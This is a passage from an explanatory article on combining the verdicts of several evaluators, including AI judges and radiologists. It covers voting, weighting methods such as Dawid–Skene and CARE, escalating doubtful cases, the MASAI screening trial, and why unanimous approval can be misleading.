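Under majority rule, the company can call two evaluators first and the third only if they disagree, since a third vote can't change the verdict when the first two agree. This gives the same verdicts as a full panel of three, with about 2.1 evaluations per payment instead of 3.

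A similar saving can be made with real judges. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Claude agreed on 88.9% of verdicts, so Gemini's vote decided the majority only on the other 11.1%. The researchers kept all three judges because every pair left some ties. Calling Gemini only for the ties would have produced the same majority verdicts with almost 30% fewer judgments.

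### Giving better evaluators more weight

A simple vote gives a careful evaluator and a careless one equal weight. If the company knows their error rates, it can do better by working out how much each verdict changes the odds of a fault. An evaluator that misses 10% of faults and flags 5% of sound payments is 18 times as likely to object to a faulty payment as to a sound one (0.90/0.05), so its objection multiplies the odds of a fault by 18. Its approval divides them by 9.5 (0.95/0.10). A careless evaluator that is wrong 40% of the time either way changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If the errors are independent, six careless evaluators would have to object to outweigh one careful evaluator's approval.

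Companies rarely know these rates. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate them from the votes alone:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each evaluator's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate how often it misses faults and raises false alarms.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is faulty.
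4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method assumes that evaluators make their errors independently for a given true answer. When they don't, it can give more weight to the wrong evaluators. In the earlier panel of eight identical AI judges and one program, the copies always form the majority, so they appear to have a perfect record, and the program appears to be wrong each time it corrects them. The method would then give the copies even more weight than a simple vote does.

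*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate quality from the habits that judges share. It treats each judge's score as a mixture of the work's true quality and other influences, such as a preference for long answers. It uses how the judges' scores vary together to separate links between particular judges from influences common to many, and assumes the strongest common influence is quality. It then gives more weight to the judges whose scores follow that influence.

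The researchers tested it with 11 to 20 small models as judges. The CARE-SVD version suits graded scores, and the CARE-Tensor version suits yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two answers. The table shows accuracy on six datasets that use yes-or-no verdicts or choices between two answers.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | 51.7% | 54.6% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
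| CivilComments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU-BETTER | 70.1% | 55.1% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU-SAFER | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 62.6% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 60.0% | 70.5% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

Dawid and Skene's method beat the majority vote on three datasets and lost to it on the other three, by 15 points on two of them. CARE-Tensor beat the majority vote on all six, but CARE-SVD lost to it on three, so a company that picks the wrong version of CARE could do worse than with a majority vote.

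Zhao and colleagues report that CARE reduced error on graded scores by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine graded scores. On the same dataset, a plain average achieved most of that reduction, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than the average's.

The main risk is that CARE assumes quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If a polished cover letter sways every judge more than the receiving report does, CARE will treat polish as quality and favour the judges most impressed by it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of cases that people have rated. Kohli, whose own panel gained little from weighting, argues that methods like CARE face the same limit when judges from different developers share errors, but didn't test this.

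### Calling more evaluators only for doubtful cases

A company can leave some cases undecided and pass them on instead of looking for a better formula. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) describes how a stricter voting threshold makes a group's answers more trustworthy but means it gives fewer of them. Suppose the three independent evaluators settle a payment only when they are unanimous. Out of 1,000 payments, they settle 851 and on average get fewer than one wrong. The other 149, including 13 or 14 faulty ones, go to the finance manager.

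Passing a doubtful case to a further evaluator is called *escalation*. It can start with a single judge, if the company knows when to trust that judge's confidence. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, give a method with a mathematical guarantee:

1. People judge a sample of cases, about 500 in the main experiments.
2. The AI judge gives a verdict and a confidence level for each of the same cases.
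3. Starting with only the most confident verdicts, the method counts how often the judge disagrees with the people. It then calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be, given the size of the sample.
4. It lowers the confidence threshold step by step and stops before that upper estimate exceeds the limit the user has set.
5. On new cases, the judge's verdict stands if its confidence is above the threshold. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the last judge isn't confident enough either, the case gets no verdict.

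If α is the limit on disagreement and δ is the accepted risk that the calibration sample was misleading, the guarantee is:

**chance of agreeing with the human majority, when a judge answers ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ**

One test used pairs of chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement with people and a δ of 10%. GPT-4 agreed with people only about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. A sequence of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave verdicts on 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91.0% of 1,000 repetitions, each with a different random sample. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence reached 85% met the target in 0.1% of the repetitions, because the model was overconfident.

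Much of the success came from a better measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues had each judge imitate five human annotators, using examples of human judgments, and measured its confidence by how much the five imitations agreed. This made the process cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once. With one imitation instead of five, it cost about a third less than asking GPT-4 once and still answered 60.9% of the cases.

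The guarantee requires the calibration cases to be a random sample of the kind of case the judge will see later. The method still met its targets when the new cases came from different chatbots, but a supplier who invents a new trick could change the cases much more. Confidence must also rise fairly steadily with the chance of agreement, and the user has to accept that some cases get no verdict.

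The guarantee also applies to average agreement, which can hide misses when faults are rare. If 5% of payments are faulty, a judge that approves everything agrees with a careful accountant 95% of the time, so it could meet a 90% target without catching any faults. A company checking payments should therefore also measure how often the judge approves payments the company knows are faulty.

### Who should get the doubtful cases

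Escalation between similar AI judges saves money but adds little accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* simulated sending Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model. On seven of nine datasets, this matched the best language model at less than half its cost. But when the second judge was a fast, low-priced language model, escalation never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. Escalation can beat the second judge only if the first is confident and right in some cases that the second would get wrong. There were few such cases because Jev and the language models share errors.

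Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for escalating to another evaluator, because repetition reinforces the judge's usual errors. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria for coding agents' work. On those criteria, a single call gave the right verdict 10.5% of the time, while a majority vote of five calls was right only 4.4% of the time.

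The largest test of escalation comes from medicine, where the extra evaluators were people. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a system in which AI software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were told to reveal these marks only after reading the images themselves, but they could see the risk scores from the start. In both groups, they could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

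*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results, which cover *interval cancers*, meaning cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

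| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to test whether the rate was at most 20% higher than with double reading. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the result met that criterion.

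Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within two years without AI support. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, which would make them overdiagnoses. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

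The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from assigning readers by risk, because the same software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. For a company with an invoice agent, the result supports combining people with a different kind of evaluator, but it doesn't show that routing cases by score would work as well without the marks.

A risk score is useful for escalation only if it is high for the cases that need a second look. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software on past mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged.

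Another design uses AI to add a reader instead of removing one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score was enough to send the case to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The study found this superior to conventional reading. The design doesn't reduce the number of routine readings, but it keeps the AI's verdict separate and ensures that every case the AI flags is discussed.

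### Different reasons for disagreeing

Whether another evaluator can settle a disagreement depends on what caused it.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The AI judge reads 90 chairs as 100 | Correct the mistake and look for others like it |
| Ambiguous instructions | The policy says to pay "on delivery", and only one evaluator counts a partial delivery | Clarify the policy and judge the invoice again |
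| Differing values | One evaluator would pay for the 90 chairs now to help a small supplier; another would pay nothing until the last ten arrive | Record both views and let someone with authority decide |

A tie-breaking vote is suited to disagreements caused by errors. If evaluators disagree because the policy is ambiguous, a vote settles one invoice, but the next evaluators will still disagree about the same words. If they disagree because their values differ, the vote only adds one more person's preference.

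To find out why evaluators disagree, the company can first ask each one which documents it relied on. If they read the facts differently, discussion or a recount may settle it. If they agree on the facts, the company can ask each one to state the rule it applied. Evaluators that agree on both the facts and the rule but still reach different verdicts probably weigh the consequences differently.

A majority vote skips these questions and can discard a correct objection. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had three AI judges decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim, with the option of reporting that the evidence conflicted. The panel wrongly chose a side in 27 cases where it did conflict. In 14 of those, all three judges made the same mistake, but in the other 13, two judges outvoted one that had not taken a side. Letting any one judge's report of conflict override the vote reduced the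 share of conflicting cases where the panel chose a side from 18.7% to 10.0%, but the panel also gave fewer definite verdicts overall.

When the same judges had no way to report a conflict, the majority took a side on 88.7% of the conflicting cases. A company whose evaluators can only approve or reject should give them a third option, such as "the documents disagree".

Wording can also change a verdict when the meaning stays the same. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four AI judges on clear cases and found that equivalent wordings flipped some verdicts. For any two judges, fewer than 20% of the cases that flipped for either one flipped for both, so a majority vote could remove many of these errors. The paper treats the flips as roughly independent, but the overlap figure doesn't establish that, because if each judge flipped on 10% of cases independently, the overlap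 would be only about 5%.

### When people disagree for good reason

Some disagreement remains even when careful people receive the same clear question. Researchers call this *human label variation*, a term associated with a 2022 paper by Barbara Plank, who studies language technology. Research that Kohli cites found that people's disagreements about what a sentence implies are systematic, not just noise. Yet the usual practice is to collect several people's answers, keep the most common one and treat the rest as mistakes.

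Reducing raters' differing grades to a single label can make an evaluator look wrong when it isn't. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the correct grade for an essay was the average of its human raters' grades, rounded to a whole level. In one collection, nearly half of these averages fell exactly halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. By that standard, one AI judge graded essays almost half a level too low on average. If the researchers had rounded down, its average error would have been almost zero.

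AI judges' confidence can help identify questions on which people differ. In Jung and colleagues' test, the share of people who chose the most popular answer averaged 90.2% when an AI judge was confident enough to answer, and 81.5% when none was. If one human expert decided the questions that no AI judge was confident enough to answer, another expert might well disagree. Disagreement among AI judges is a rougher guide. In Kohli's panel, its correlation with disagreement among people was only 0.30.

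For questions of this kind, the company can keep the full result, such as "six of ten reviewers would approve", next to the final decision. It shouldn't do this when reviewers disagree about a fact, such as the number of chairs delivered, because recording a miscount as a minority view would leave the mistake uncorrected.

### When everyone agrees

Unanimous approval can be misleading if one shared fault could make every evaluator approve. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that beyond a certain point, more agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be right.

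Suppose 10% of payments are faulty, and each evaluator independently misses 10% of faulty payments and flags 10% of sound ones. There is also a 1% chance that the whole process has failed and approves everything, perhaps because the software records every verdict as "approve". A faulty payment gets n approvals if the process has failed, or if it works and all n evaluators miss the fault. A sound payment gets n approvals if the process has failed, or if it works and nobody raises a false alarm. The chances are:

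**faulty and approved by all n = 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1^n)**

**sound and approved by all n = 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9^n)**

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives the chance that a unanimously approved payment is faulty.

| Approvals, with no objections | Chance of a fault if the process can't fail | Chance of a fault with a 1% risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.17% |
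| 10 | Almost zero | 0.31% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 2.1% |

Three approvals are more reassuring than one, but thirty are less reassuring than either. Thirty working evaluators would almost always raise a few false alarms about a sound payment, and would all approve it only about 4% of the time. Thirty approvals therefore raise the chance that the process has failed from 1% to 21%. If it has failed, the payment is as likely to be faulty as any other, despite the approvals.

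Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to witnesses who identify a suspect in a police line-up. They assume a 50% chance of guilt before the line-up and a 1% chance that the line-up is biased in a way that makes nearly every witness pick the suspect. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten matching identifications are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues also cite an ancient Jewish rule under which a court that unanimously condemned a defendant to death had to acquit.

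The effect depends on how often working evaluators raise false alarms. If each flagged only 1% of sound payments, thirty approvals would be normal, and the chance of a fault would stay at about 0.15%. Adding evaluators still couldn't bring it much lower, but the company could plant a faulty invoice to test directly whether the process approves everything. If all thirty evaluators approve the invoice, the company knows what to repair.
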